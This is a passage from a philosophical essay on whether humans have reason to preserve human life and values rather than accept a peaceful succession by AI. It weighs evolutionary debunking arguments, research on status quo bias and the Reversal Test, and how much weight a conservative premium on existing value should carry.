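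In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) defends realism by arguing that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a given claim about value is true, and the other side if it is false. Either way, Skarsaune concludes, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts that realists already had. The same argument might apply to the claim that human life is valuable. If the claim is true, selection has led us to a true belief. If it is false, a sceptic about the value of human life is right, but not because of realism.

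This may be a good defence of realism, but it is less useful to the woman, because she wants to know which of the two possibilities is true.

Both replies do show, though, that if human life is valuable, her belief that it is needn't be a fluke. She may therefore go on relying on the belief when she makes up her own mind, provided that she was entitled to it before she heard the debunking argument. Neither reply helps her convince someone who never had the belief.

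Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, replies more boldly that evolution might have tracked moral truth after all. Artiga argues that the three main objections to this idea are flawed, and that it is less implausible than most people have assumed. If Artiga is right, realists gain more than a third factor would give them, because humans would have inherited some ability to detect moral truths. Successors who hadn't learned from us might lack that ability. That would be a small step towards showing that human values are better.

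But the skill would have to be very uneven. Street points out that humans have a deep tendency to think outsiders deserve worse treatment, and it isn't plausible that this tendency developed because outsiders really deserve it. The tracking account also explains little about why people don't make countless other possible judgements, such as that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Its only explanation is that such judgements are false, while the rival explanation is that they would have been useless or harmful to our ancestors. So tracking still seems the least promising of these replies.

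### Pleasure and pain

Realists often think they are on safest ground with pain. If they are right, that is awkward for conservatives.

Street argues that the badness of pain depends on the attitude of the creature that feels it. On the definition Street finds plausible, a sensation is a pain partly because the creature who has it is unreflectively inclined to want it to stop. Some patients who have had certain drugs or operations report that they feel the same sensation as before, but that it no longer bothers them. Street extends the example to a man with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. He still has good reasons to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it. If so, realists can't use pain as an example of value that doesn't depend on attitudes.

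Critics reply that realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit never denied this. They think the badness of pain is independent of our *beliefs* about what is bad, but not of the feelings that make a sensation painful. Believing that agony is fine, for example, doesn't make a man in agony better off. This seems a fair description of what many realists want to claim.

But if only this kind of realism survives, it protects the value of well-being but not that of paintings, colleges and funeral songs. Shiller could still argue that the successors would suffer less, while Cohen could no longer argue that the things they replaced were valuable for their own sakes. This would be worse for the woman than a debunking argument that undermined all values, because then Shiller would have no case either.

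### Debunking some values and keeping others

A debunker may therefore prefer to reject only the suspicious values. The tendency to think less of outsiders is a good candidate. It probably spread because people who had it mostly helped relatives and those likely to help them back, and many people now reject it.

The evolutionary origin of our tendency to favour our own group can't be the whole reason for rejecting it, since love of one's children has a similar origin and hardly anyone rejects that. Street thinks we reject some of our basic tendencies because of other things we value. People get to know outsiders, find that they grieve and make jokes like everyone else, and can't see why the border should matter. The evolutionary explanation then helps them dismiss the lingering feeling that it does. Similarly, a teacher who discovers that she gives lower marks when she is hungry will mark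 the essays again, because her hunger isn't part of her own standards for a good essay.

Cohen's argument can survive this kind of debunking, because the value premise covers a long list of particular things and we can cross some of them off. If we conclude that a ceremony that exists to humiliate outsiders has no value, then there was never a reason to preserve it. Friendship, science and three-part singing can stay on the list unless something else we value counts against them. The same goes for Scheffler's argument, except that someone must also value each thing that stays.

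Loyalty to humanity is more vulnerable to debunking, because AI successors would be outsiders to us. A debunker could say that this loyalty is the same old tendency to treat outsiders worse, now applied to other kinds of beings. But the judgement people have rejected is that being an outsider is itself a reason for worse treatment. Someone loyal to humanity can treat any AIs that exist fairly and still not want them as heirs. That preference survives debunking if it doesn't conflict with her other values, and for many people it probably doesn't.

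It is unclear whose standards should decide which values survive debunking. A utilitarian may keep pleasure and pain but reject attachment to particular things as a leftover from life in small groups. A conservative can keep the attachments and reply that evolution explains our horror of pain at least as well as it explains them. Both test values against other values, and a realist debunker can ask where those came from. If value depends on attitudes, testing values this way is legitimate, but people with different standpoints will keep different ones.

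So selective debunking doesn't show that we should give up our attachment to human life, but a conservative can't assume that this attachment will survive debunking. If pleasure and pain were the only values that survived, a person or a tradition would matter only for the experiences it produced, and Cohen's argument would fail because its value premise would be false.

### Parental love and the knowledge of its causes

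Conservatives might answer that we don't usually abandon our attachments when we find out what caused them. Love of one's children is the best example, but it is also a hard case for conservatives, because Street cites the judgement that we should care for our offspring as a typical product of natural selection.

Consider a mother who reads, in the week after giving birth, about how hormones and natural selection produce love for a newborn. She also realises that she would have loved a different baby just as much if the nurses had handed her the wrong one. Before this, she may have believed three things:

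- Her baby is the most beautiful on the ward.
- She has a special reason to look after this baby.
- The baby matters, whoever its parents are.

She should probably give up the belief about beauty. The other mothers feel the same way about their babies for the same reason, and they can't all be right. But she loses nothing important, and she can laugh about it.

Her belief that she has a special reason to look after the baby is compatible with the other mothers' beliefs that they have special reasons to look after theirs. Her belief rests partly on the facts that she is the baby's mother and that the baby depends on her, which the explanation doesn't cast doubt on. A debunker can still question whether such facts give her a reason, but a biological cause alone doesn't make her love less appropriate.

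Some attachments seem to lose their justification when we discover their causes. Suppose a company puts a drug in the office coffee that makes its staff adore the company. An employee who finds out has good reason to distrust his devotion. Now suppose an adoption agency secretly gives the same drug to a new father, and he comes to adore his son. He should be furious with the agency, but it would be very strange for him to conclude that he ought to love the boy less. The drug would have worked in both cases whether or not the attachment was deserved, so that can't be why the employee should distrust his devotion. The difference is that the boy is worth loving and the company probably isn't.

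It can therefore be rational to keep an attachment after discovering that its cause was blind, as long as its object is worth valuing. This removes one of the two threats to Scheffler's argument, since people who learn why they are attached to human life needn't stop being attached to it. The other threat remains, because the father's confidence that the boy matters presumably has a blind cause too, and the drug example relies on the undefended assumption that he does.

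It is hard to regret taking for granted that a baby matters. Most people are more certain of this than of any premise in the debunking argument, and it can be reasonable to reject an argument when its conclusion is harder to believe than the denial of one of its premises. The debunker will reply that selection would have made us this certain whether or not babies mattered, and after that neither side has much more to say that could persuade the other.

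Parental love may also be a poor model for love of humanity. A baby would suffer if its mother stopped caring, but people who are never born can't suffer because we lost interest in having descendants. Still, need can't fully explain why parental love survives debunking. Learning the biology of grief won't convince a father whose son has died that he should stop caring about the boy's memory, even though the boy no longer needs anything from him.

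A successionist can use the same point. If the AI singers discovered that their training had made them love the valley's songs, they would have no more reason to stop singing than the mother has to stop loving her baby.

### What each view keeps

The table assumes that realism is true and that each kind of debunking succeeds. Its conclusions are part of the reconstruction, since neither Cohen nor Scheffler drew them.

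| View | Global debunking | Selective debunking | Debunking of superiority only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's | Only a conditional: *if* human life is valuable, there is reason to keep it | A reason to keep each thing whose value passes; none if only pleasure and pain pass | The whole argument |
| Scheffler's | The feelings of attachment, but no justified belief that they are reasons | A reason to keep each thing that people value and whose value passes | The whole argument |
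| Loyalty | The bare preference for humans | A reason to favour humans, if it can be separated from contempt for outsiders | The whole argument |

The last column shows the advantage of not claiming that humans are better than their AI successors. A successionist who proves only that evolution has made us overrate ourselves hasn't weakened any of the three views.

The first column looks bad for the conservative reasons, but it is no better for successionists, because debunking also undermines their belief that the successors would live better. The results are also completely different if value depends on attitudes. In that case, Scheffler's argument survives almost intact, as does the argument from loyalty, for people who would still have the relevant attitudes after reflection. Cohen's argument also survives for those people, but it no longer gives everyone else a reason.

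The real danger that remains is selective debunking, which could remove the conservative's premises while sparing the successionist's. A successionist would need a reason to distrust our attachment to existing things that doesn't apply equally to our dislike of suffering. Evidence that the attachment is a mistake by our own standards, like the hungry teacher's marks, would be a better candidate than its evolutionary origin. That origin isn't such a reason, because our dislike of suffering evolved too.

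## Whether the preference for what exists is only a bias

Psychologists may already have evidence of that kind. They have found that people often prefer an option because it is the existing one, even when the experimenters chose at random which option that would be, a tendency called status quo bias. A successionist can use this finding to make a second debunking argument. She can grant that friendship and funeral songs are valuable and object only to the wish to keep them, on the grounds that the woman who refuses the successors would have wanted to keep whatever happened to exist.

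### Mugs, portfolios and old paintings

In a well-known series of experiments, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to randomly chosen participants. The owners wanted around $7 to part with a mug, but people without one would pay only around $3 (Gal, 2006, *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*). *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a simpler version, in which students who had filled in a questionnaire received either a mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar and could swap by holding up a card marked "Trade". The gifts were assigned at random, so about half the students should have wanted to swap, but about 90 percent kept what they had.

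Those students may have grown fond of their mugs, and Bostrom and Ord accept that this needn't be irrational. Fondness is less likely to explain the results in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser 1988), because its 486 students owned none of the options and only imagined choosing between them. In one scenario, a student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments. The inheritance is cash in the neutral version, while in the others much of it is already in one of the four investments and moving it costs almost nothing. In the neutral version, 32 percent of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47 percent when the money was already in bonds and 21 percent when it was already in another investment.

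Pooling all their scenarios, Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the effect in two equations. If *p* is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, then roughly

- share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83*p*
- share when another option is the status quo = 0.83*p*

If two options were equally popular, about 59 percent of people would choose whichever was already in place. The bias has a larger effect on options that fewer people would otherwise choose. An option that 10 percent of people would choose anyway gains about 15 points from being the status quo, while one that 90 percent would choose gains only about 2.

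Other experiments suggest that people also think existing things are better. In experiments by the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall, participants rated an existing state of affairs above an alternative, and found a shape more attractive the more common the researchers said it was, according to part of the psychologists' summary quoted in the blog post *Status Quo Institution Bias*. According to the University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?*, five further studies by the same psychologists found that people gave higher ratings to a policy, a medical practice, a painting, a tree and a consumer good when they believed it had been around longer.

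### How well the findings hold up

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios with two groups of just over 300 Americans each. They found the bias again when people divided a road safety budget, invested an inheritance or chose between college jobs, but found little or no sign of it when people chose the colour of a new car.

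Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car was different because changing the colour costs nothing, the result is certain, and people know which colours they like. Someone deciding whether to leave a job may think about moving house and losing friends even if the scenario doesn't mention them. If participants did this, some of the apparent bias was ordinary prudence.

The bias may also vary considerably between people. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) argues that the preference for existing and long-standing things depends on how much a person resists change. In a reanalysis of earlier American data, the more Republican participants were the ones who favoured a long-standing practice. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, likewise found that people differ in how readily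 they take age as a sign of goodness, and that this predicts how legitimate they think social inequality is. This is a difficulty for Cohen, who wanted to conserve valuable things without conserving injustice, because people may find the two harder to separate than they are in theory.

The cause of this preference is also disputed. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Gal thinks the preference can be explained without loss aversion. On his account, people need a motive to act, and their preferences are often too vague to supply one, so they keep what they have. He asked 110 students to imagine that they owned a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and could exchange it for one from the other city. Over 85 percent kept their own coin, although presumably hardly any of them cared where it was minted.

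If Gal is right, many of these experiments show an absence of preference, and we can learn little from them about people who love what they have. The woman who refuses has a motive for refusing. But inertia probably isn't the only cause, because it doesn't explain why people rate a painting more highly when they think it is old.

In *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024) found that people demanded more justification for a change than for leaving things alone. The difference was about 0.7 of a standard deviation across seven samples with 535 people in total. This could be a bias, or it could be a sensible habit for people who know more about what they have than about what they are being offered.

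### The Reversal Test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to tell when a preference for the status quo is a mistake. Their main example is safe technology for raising human intelligence, which many people think would have bad consequences. They ask these people whether *lowering* intelligence would be good. Nearly everyone says no, and so has to believe that intelligence is now at a level where a small change either way would make things worse. The general rule is:

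Under the Reversal Test, someone who thinks it would be bad to change a parameter in either direction should explain why no change to it could improve matters. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is about probability. Suppose you move into a house with the heating set to 17 degrees, and your partner objects to both 16 and 18. If the last owners chose 17 after years of experiment, your partner may be right. If a child knocked the dial to 17, it would be a remarkable coincidence for that to be the best temperature.

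Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to meet the challenge. Evolution may have set the parameter at a good level, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body. The disadvantages of changing it may outweigh the benefits, which could be why the United States keeps its customary units. The change may be too risky. Or we may have no reason to create people with better lives, only to benefit those who exist or will exist anyway. They think all four fail for intelligence, but they don't think the test always supports change. For example, making everyone four inches taller would require replacing many doorways and have no obvious benefit.

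A second test, the *Double Reversal Test*, is meant to take account of all four replies at once. Suppose a poison gets into the water and will slightly damage everyone's brain, so doctors offset the damage with a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make people cleverer than they ever were. Surely we shouldn't add more poison to keep them as they are. Under this test, if we would make a change to preserve the status quo against a threat, and wouldn't undo it once the threat had passed, there is a strong initial case for making the change even without the threat.

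Bostrom and Ord's argument is persuasive about intelligence. People who wouldn't poison the water to bring intelligence back down to its present level can't be very attached to that level. A conservative could object that poisoning people differs morally from declining to enhance them, but Bostrom and Ord are comparing the consequences, which are much the same.

### Testing the weight parents give their own children

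We can apply the Reversal Test to a human value. Suppose people give their own child's interests about fifty times as much weight as those of a stranger's child (the number is invented), and a safe drug could change that weight. Lowering it to forty sounds bad, because some children might get less care. Raising it to sixty also sounds bad, because parents would cheat and bribe a little more to get their children ahead. Under the test, anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why fifty is right.

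Evolution is a poor answer. Selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, and the devotion that once kept children from starving now also raises the price of houses near good schools. The disruption of change is a better answer, since schools, courts and inheritance laws are all set up for parents who put their own children first. But we can adapt the laws, and Bostrom and Ord would point out that the disruption happens once while the benefits last. Risk may be the best answer, because if a few of the least devoted parents stopped caring altogether, the harm to their children could easily outweigh a small gain in fairness.

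Perhaps the woman who refuses the successors should admit that fifty is unlikely to be exactly right. She never claimed that human values were ideal, and she might even accept forty-five. She wants there still to be parents who love their children, and a small adjustment wouldn't end that.

Bostrom and Ord note that their reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain a good stopping point. Eliminating parental love would be such a change, and someone can believe it would be a disaster without believing that the current amount is perfect.

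The test is even harder to apply to succession itself. If the parameter is the number of humans, we can ask a person who doesn't want it to fall to zero whether she would like it to rise. She can say that either seven or nine billion would be fine. She doesn't think the present number is best, so there is nothing suspicious to explain. If the parameter is the number of AI successors, it is already zero and can't go lower.

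Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise. Succession looks like a case where it isn't much use. Clarke also argues that they need to modify the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes, and that they missed a way to meet this burden.

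Bostrom and Ord claim only that failing the reversal test gives grounds for suspecting bias. If that simply means we should look harder at the preference, few people could object. Failing the test doesn't prove bias, because someone may have a reason for a preference without being able to state it. An experienced nurse, for example, may be right that a patient looks wrong before she can say why.

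Clarke doesn't think every conservative answer works, though. In *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring*, Browne and Clarke (2019) consider the objection that enhancements are liable to produce worse results than intended, and conclude that it matters much less than opponents of enhancement suppose. Conservatives sometimes add that the change would be irreversible. This point is stronger against succession than against most enhancements, because someone taking an enhancement drug can usually stop, but once the last humans have died, no human would be left to reverse the handover.

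The argument that people get used to new things has a similar limit. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of coffee, which some countries once banned. But the people who distrusted coffee, or at least their grandchildren, were around to change their minds, whereas after a handover to AI successors there may be no humans left to do so.

### Why subjective theories can't condemn the bias

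Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as irrational. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines it more neutrally, as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. If you would lose the preference on learning that the state of affairs wasn't the status quo, that is a good sign of the bias. Whether such a preference is irrational depends on what makes any preference irrational, and Nebel considers two kinds of theory about that.

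On a subjective theory, our reasons come from our preferences, and no preference is irrational simply because of what it is a preference for. Such theories are important in economics, but economists also tend to call status quo bias irrational. Nebel argues that these two positions conflict.

A subjectivist can criticise a preference that we would lose if we were well informed and thinking clearly. This criticism applies to someone who stays in a bad job only because he doesn't know what else is available. But researchers have found status quo bias even where people knew as much about the alternatives as about the status quo, so more information wouldn't obviously remove it. The subjectivist might add that an ideal chooser wouldn't know which option was the status quo. As Nebel says, this assumes that the status quo is irrelevant. Stipulating that ideal choosers don't drink coffee would likewise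 fail to show that drinking a lot of it is irrational.

The other possible complaint is that the bias is arbitrary. Nebel compares it with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on Wednesday. This seems irrational because there is nothing special about Tuesdays. But if "nothing special" means that the day gives him no reason to care less about pain, the complaint assumes that some reasons don't come from preferences, which subjectivists deny.

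Critics who call this preference a bias could instead say that a preference is arbitrary if it is based on a distinction that isn't a real division in nature. Nebel replies with the example of Negative Nancy, whose greatest aim is to count negatively charged particles, though she doesn't enjoy it. Her aim seems arbitrary even though electric charge is clearly a natural division. The category "what exists now" is also no less natural than "me", and hardly anyone thinks it irrational to prefer an outcome because it is better for oneself.

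The status quo often came about by accident, but that alone doesn't settle whether we should keep it. In Nebel's example, a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any accidents or expense. Many people think Parliament would have no reason to prefer the left. A subjectivist may say this is because the original choice of side was arbitrary. But whether there was a good motive for that choice centuries ago doesn't determine whether the preference is rational today.

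Nebel may be too quick to excuse the bias here. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students noticed that a scenario labelled one option as the status quo, they said the label shouldn't make much difference. So it had influenced them in a way they didn't endorse, much as hunger influences a teacher's marking. A subjectivist can call that a mistake without appealing to reasons independent of what people want. But if value depends on attitudes, the criticism doesn't apply to someone who has thought about why she prefers existing things and still endorses the preference, so it is weak against the woman who refuses.

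### When the bias could be rational

On objective theories, reasons to prefer something come from its features. These theories could justify some preference for what exists if Cohen is right that we have reason to preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones, since that reason applies only to existing things. The reason also depends on the things being valuable, because merely existing doesn't make something good. Nebel accepts that being the status quo isn't in itself a reason to prefer something.

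Nebel uses the example of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives Job ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Even if Job counts his losses and gains correctly, he still has reason to wish his first family had been kept and to regret the exchange.

Cohen's principle also gives opponents of enhancement an answer to the Reversal Test. They can say that either raising or lowering human intelligence would damage something valuable that exists, such as our present ways of life, without claiming that our intelligence is ideal. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for enhancement may be stronger than the reasons to preserve what exists. The principle also gives no reason to keep things that aren't valuable for their own sakes, such as the British practice of driving on the left.

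Cohen denied that Bostrom and Ord's criticism applied to him, because they were writing about the value of consequences and he was writing about how to treat valuable things. Nebel isn't convinced, and shares the suspicion in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that Cohen's view reflects status quo bias. Nebel argues that if we have a reason to preserve something, an outcome in which we preserve it may be better for that reason.

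To support this, Nebel imagines that two strangers are drowning and that I could save them only by taking a lifebuoy from my mother, who would then drown. Fewer people would die if I took it, but leaving it with my mother seems right, and Nebel thinks that my acting rightly can make the outcome better overall. Consequentialists will reject this, because they think the goodness of an outcome is what makes an act right. The woman who refuses doesn't need to settle the dispute, because she can have a reason to keep human life whether or not keeping it improves the world.

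Nebel acknowledges that his defence is conditional, since he offers no new argument for Cohen's principle, which he had come to doubt by 2021. A successionist who rejects the principle will still see the preference as only a bias. But Nebel shows that the psychological evidence alone isn't enough to settle the issue. We can't call the woman's preference an error until we know whether existing valuable things deserve special treatment, which is the philosophical question we started with.

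Even if the principle is true, it justifies a preference for existing things only if the preference depends on their value. A man who can't throw anything away will keep his grandmother's letters, but he will also keep broken umbrellas, so he is right about the letters only by luck. Experiments with mugs and coins suggest that many of us have a milder tendency to keep what we have regardless of its value.

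### Preferences that change with the status quo

If a gallery owns painting *x*, a conservative would rather keep it than swap it for *y*, but if the gallery had owned *y*, she would rather have kept *y*. She seems to prefer each painting to the other. The usual answer in behavioural economics, from Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is that preferences depend on a reference point. Here the reference point is whichever painting exists, so she never holds both preferences at once.

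This avoids the contradiction, but it could also excuse sour grapes. The philosopher Dale Dorsey describes Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer, failed, became a painter and trained herself to prefer painting. Dorsey thinks her new preference doesn't show that painting is better for her, because whether one life is better than another can't depend on which is more likely to happen. Nebel replies that this is too strict, since the United States has a reason to keep its customary units that depends entirely on already using them. He adds that if he asks whether he would be better off as a great basketball player than as a decent philosopher, it isn't clear why he should ignore his love of philosophy.

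But Nebel agrees that learning to like painting doesn't make it the better life. Having the preference may be good for Erin because it spares her frustration, but that isn't evidence that the life she prefers is better. If she found out that she could succeed as a dancer after all, she would have some reason to stay a painter, since switching would mean losing her idea of herself as one, though that reason might be very weak.

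The same distinction applies to people who are sure succession is coming. Learning to welcome it may make their lives more pleasant, but their contentment wouldn't be evidence that succession is good. The successors' contentment wouldn't be evidence either, since they would naturally prefer the world they were in.

Nebel also suggests, more tentatively, that we may sometimes need the status quo as a reference point. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not always be transitive, so that outcome A could be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. If so, we might find that every option is worse than some other. Comparing each one with how things are now would at least give us a way to choose. Few people will want to rest the case for humanity on this argument, though, and it doesn't rule out change, because the successors might be much better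 than the status quo.

Nebel warns that even if we have some reason to keep existing things, the bias may lead us to give that reason too much weight or to use it as a rationalisation. He thinks we should be most careful where the status quo involves injustice or harm, because these usually matter more than preservation.

### Do mugs tell us anything about cathedrals?

Cohen could reply that the experiments don't test his principle. They involved mugs, health plans and municipal bonds, which are useful, while his principle is about things that are valuable for their own sakes. People could be biased in the experiments and still be right to favor existing things of that kind, such as cathedrals.

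That is a fair defence of the principle, but the experiments may also weaken the evidence for it. Cohen relied on our reluctance to see a fine statue destroyed to make way for a finer one. If people are also reluctant to exchange one quarter for another, some of their reluctance about the statue may have the same cause. We can't tell how much, because nobody seems to have tested statues and quarters together.

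The studies of existence and age come closer to Cohen's subject, since they include paintings and trees. But they mostly show that people rate things more highly for existing or for being old. Cohen's conservative doesn't make this error, because she can agree that the replacement would be better and still want to keep the original. So these studies are better evidence against someone who thinks human life is superior than against someone who accepts that the successors' lives would be better.

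A more useful experiment would compare the two kinds of thing directly. Participants could read about a town with room for one of two murals, which experts admire equally. Some would read that the first mural is already on the wall, some that the second is, and some that the town hasn't commissioned either yet. Other participants would read the same three versions about two equally reliable water pumps. If a mural or pump already exists, the town has booked a free replacement that will go ahead unless the participant cancels it, so nobody could keep the old one just by doing nothing.

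Everyone would then rate both options, read the versions that other participants saw, and have a chance to change their answer. The likely explanations predict different results:

| What drives the preference | Murals compared with pumps | Ratings | After reading the other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general habit of favouring what exists | Similar effect for both | Little difference | Many people say it shouldn't have mattered |
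| A belief that existing things are better | Could affect both | Higher for whichever exists | People who notice the pattern lower their rating |
| The kind of reason Cohen describes | Much larger effect for murals | Little difference | People stand by their answer, and think the others were right to save the other mural |

The last column matters most. If a participant saved the first mural and thinks someone else was right to save the second, she thinks each town had a reason to keep the mural it had. She isn't confused about which mural is better.

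The experiment is worth repeating with a real drawing, since people may be more sentimental about imaginary murals than about real ones they have to make room for. No result could show that the participants were right. But if people saved pumps as readily as murals, and changed their minds once they saw the other versions, our reluctance to replace valuable things would no longer be much support for Cohen's principle.

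## How much the conservative reason weighs, and whether it would protect AIs too

A participant who saves the old mural and stands by her answer would probably still let the town knock down the wall to build a hospital. So even if the woman who refuses the successors has a real reason to keep human life, other reasons could outweigh it, most obviously that the successors would live much better than we do.

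Cohen declined to say how large his bias should be. The simplest way to fill the gap is to treat it as a premium in proportion to the value of the existing thing. If the thing is worth *v* and the premium is *k*, the rule is:

*Keep the thing unless the replacement is worth more than v(1 + k).*

With *k* = 0.5, a town that owns a tapestry worth 10 should turn down one worth 14 but accept one worth 16. Quigley uses a similar multiplier, and gives the example of a conservative who treats familiar things as 1.2 times as valuable as they are (*k* = 0.2). Someone who treated them as three times as valuable (*k* = 2) would be extreme and, Quigley thinks, indefensible. By comparison, *k* = 0.5 is fairly generous to the conservative.

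The premium could be flat rather than proportional to value, and Bader points out that the difference matters when we can save only some existing things. Suppose a flood threatens a cathedral worth 10 and eight chapels worth 1 each, and we can save either the cathedral or the chapels. A proportional premium raises both totals by the same factor, so we should still save the cathedral. A flat premium of 2 per building raises the cathedral's total to 12 and the chapels' to 24, so we should save the chapels. With a flat premium, the case for keeping humanity would also depend on whether we count it as one thing or as several thousand languages, religions and crafts. That seems arbitrary, so a proportional premium is probably the better model.

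### A very large future

The premium works well for tapestries because the old and new ones are worth roughly the same. Possible futures can differ in value by much more. By a fairly conservative estimate, the human future will contain 10¹⁶ people if nothing cuts it short.

Suppose a good human life has a value of 1, and gentle succession would end languages, traditions and a species whose combined noninstrumental value is a trillion (10¹²). That equals the value of a trillion good lives, over a hundred times the number of people now alive. With *k* = 0.5, succession would be justified only if it brought a gain of more than 1.5 × 10¹². Now suppose there would be 10¹⁶ successors instead of 10¹⁶ future humans, and each successor's life would be 1 percent better. The gain would be 10¹⁴, nearly seventy times what the rule requires. To justify refusing, the woman would need a *k* of at least 99.

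The swamping objection is that a large enough future will outweigh any fixed premium we put on existing value. Conservatives can't answer this objection by making the premium enormous, because they would then have to keep a leaking village hall when they could have one fifty times better. Quigley accepts that we shouldn't pass up very large improvements, and Cohen allowed for them too.

The woman could count humanity's future as part of its present value. A fire that destroys a painting tonight also takes away the centuries it would have lasted, so perhaps ending humanity takes away everything humans would have gone on to do. Then *v* is about 10¹⁶, and a 1 percent improvement is far too small. But this calculation includes the lives of people in 2300, and Cohen's principle gives no reason to create those people for their own sakes. The calculation also stops helping her if Shiller is right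 that artificial creatures would need fewer resources. If the same resources supported ten times as many of them, they would be worth about 10¹⁷ in total, far more than the 1.5 × 10¹⁶ that the rule requires.

A better answer is that keeping humanity would take up only a small part of so large a future. Suppose humans stay on Earth, the successors have everywhere else, and Earth accounts for one ten-thousandth of the 10¹⁶ lives. Giving the successors Earth as well would improve 10¹² lives by 1 percent each, a gain of only 10¹⁰. The premium more than outweighs that gain, even though it was too small to outweigh the gain from succession everywhere. If the successors lived twice as well as humans, the gain would be 10¹², which is still less than the premium, but it would exceed the premium if Earth could also hold ten times as many of them. A bounded premium therefore supports keeping some humans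 much more strongly than it supports keeping the whole future human.

The swamping objection also requires confidence that the successors would be better. If there is a 1 percent chance that they would feel nothing and their lives would be worth nothing, the expected loss cancels a 1 percent gain. That is an impartial reason for caution, though, and good evidence that they were conscious would remove it.

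### Whether the reason belongs in the sum

The same arithmetic would justify killing everyone now alive, since a gain of 10¹⁴ is more than ten thousand times the 8 billion lives lost. Hardly anyone accepts this, and Shiller rules out force. So most people seem to think that some reasons aren't just amounts of value to be added up, and the conservative reason could be one of them.

The philosopher Richard Chappell discusses this possibility in *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008), a blog post about a workshop at which Cohen defended his view. One participant pointed out that if we reasonably prefer an old thing to a better replacement, some feature of the old thing, such as its existence or its history with us, must explain why. That feature looks like a source of extra value, especially to philosophers who define a thing's value by the reasons we have to want it. Chappell replies that we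 could define value more narrowly, using only the reasons a detached observer would have. Other reasons could then favour the old thing without making it more valuable. On this reading, Cohen can agree with the maximizer about how much value each thing has but disagree about how to respond to that value.

This reply has a cost, because Cohen wanted even a detached observer to have a reason to keep a fresco.

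Keeping the conservative reason out of the sum of value also doesn't settle how much it weighs. A promise isn't an amount of good either, but we may break one to save a life. Since Cohen allows that a large enough gain can justify replacement, we still have to weigh that gain against the reason to conserve. The reply blocks the swamping objection only if our reason to create a better future doesn't keep growing with the number of people in it.

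There is some support for that. Suppose a couple learn that if they have a child, her descendants will eventually include a billion happy people. That would be wonderful, but few of us would think the couple had to have her, or that they would have to if the number were a trillion. Nebel's view would explain this. If existing can't be better for someone than never existing, concern for people's good gives us no reason to create them. The 10¹⁶ possible successors then add nothing to the case for succession, and even a small conservative reason is enough to refuse. (The separateness of people's goods wouldn't be enough by itself. Nebel notes that height and width are separate quantities, and we can still compare them.)

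But if possible people give us no reasons, it is hard to explain why burning coal is wrong even when it changes who will exist, and Shiller's argument starts from that judgement. A more modest position is that a better future gives us a reason to create it but doesn't require us to. The woman can then admit that refusing would make the outcome worse and still be entitled to refuse. This is a good answer to anyone who says she must accept the successors, but it is less useful against Shiller, who says only that dying out would be good and decent.

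### Whether conservatism conflicts with "better than"

Bentham's Bulldog offers a different objection in *Against Conservatism About Value*. It relies on "better than" being transitive, and begins by distinguishing two versions of conservatism.

*One-shot conservatism* is the view that replacing something valuable is bad only at the moment it happens. Suppose replacing your child counts as −1,000, and the new child would be happier by 1,500. The view then implies that the exchange is worth making, which conservatism was supposed to rule out.

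*Long-term conservatism* holds that the loss stays bad for as long as the original would have lasted. Destroying a painting that would have survived another hundred years is bad for a hundred years. The argument against this version is:

1. In one world, a single barely happy person lives forever.
2. In another, this person dies after a hundred years and a slightly happier person takes over. For a long-term conservative, this world is worse.
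3. Replacing the second person a century later with someone happier still makes things worse again, and so does every later replacement.
4. "Better than" is transitive, so after any number of replacements, the world is worse than the one with the lone immortal.
5. But after enough replacements, the people are so happy that the world seems like a utopia.

Long-term conservatism gives strange results even without the last two steps. Suppose the immortal's happiness is worth 1 a year, and each newcomer's is worth 0.01 more than the last. Suppose also that each loss subtracts, in every later year, half of what the lost person would have enjoyed that year. After one replacement, the world scores 1.01 − 0.5 = 0.51 a year. After two it scores 1.02 − 0.5 − 0.505 = 0.015, and after three it scores −0.485. The person then alive is happier than anyone before, yet the world counts as worse than nothing.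 Conservatives should give up this version whatever they think about transitivity.

A reader commenting on the post objects to the example of the immortal. An endless life contains far more happiness than a life of a hundred years, so a world where people live forever may be closer to utopia than one where happier people keep dying. This seems right about people, but the argument can be made with paintings instead. Suppose one pleasant watercolour hangs on a wall forever, while on another wall someone replaces the picture every century with a slightly finer one, until it is a masterpiece. Most people would probably prefer the second wall, so the argument still holds.

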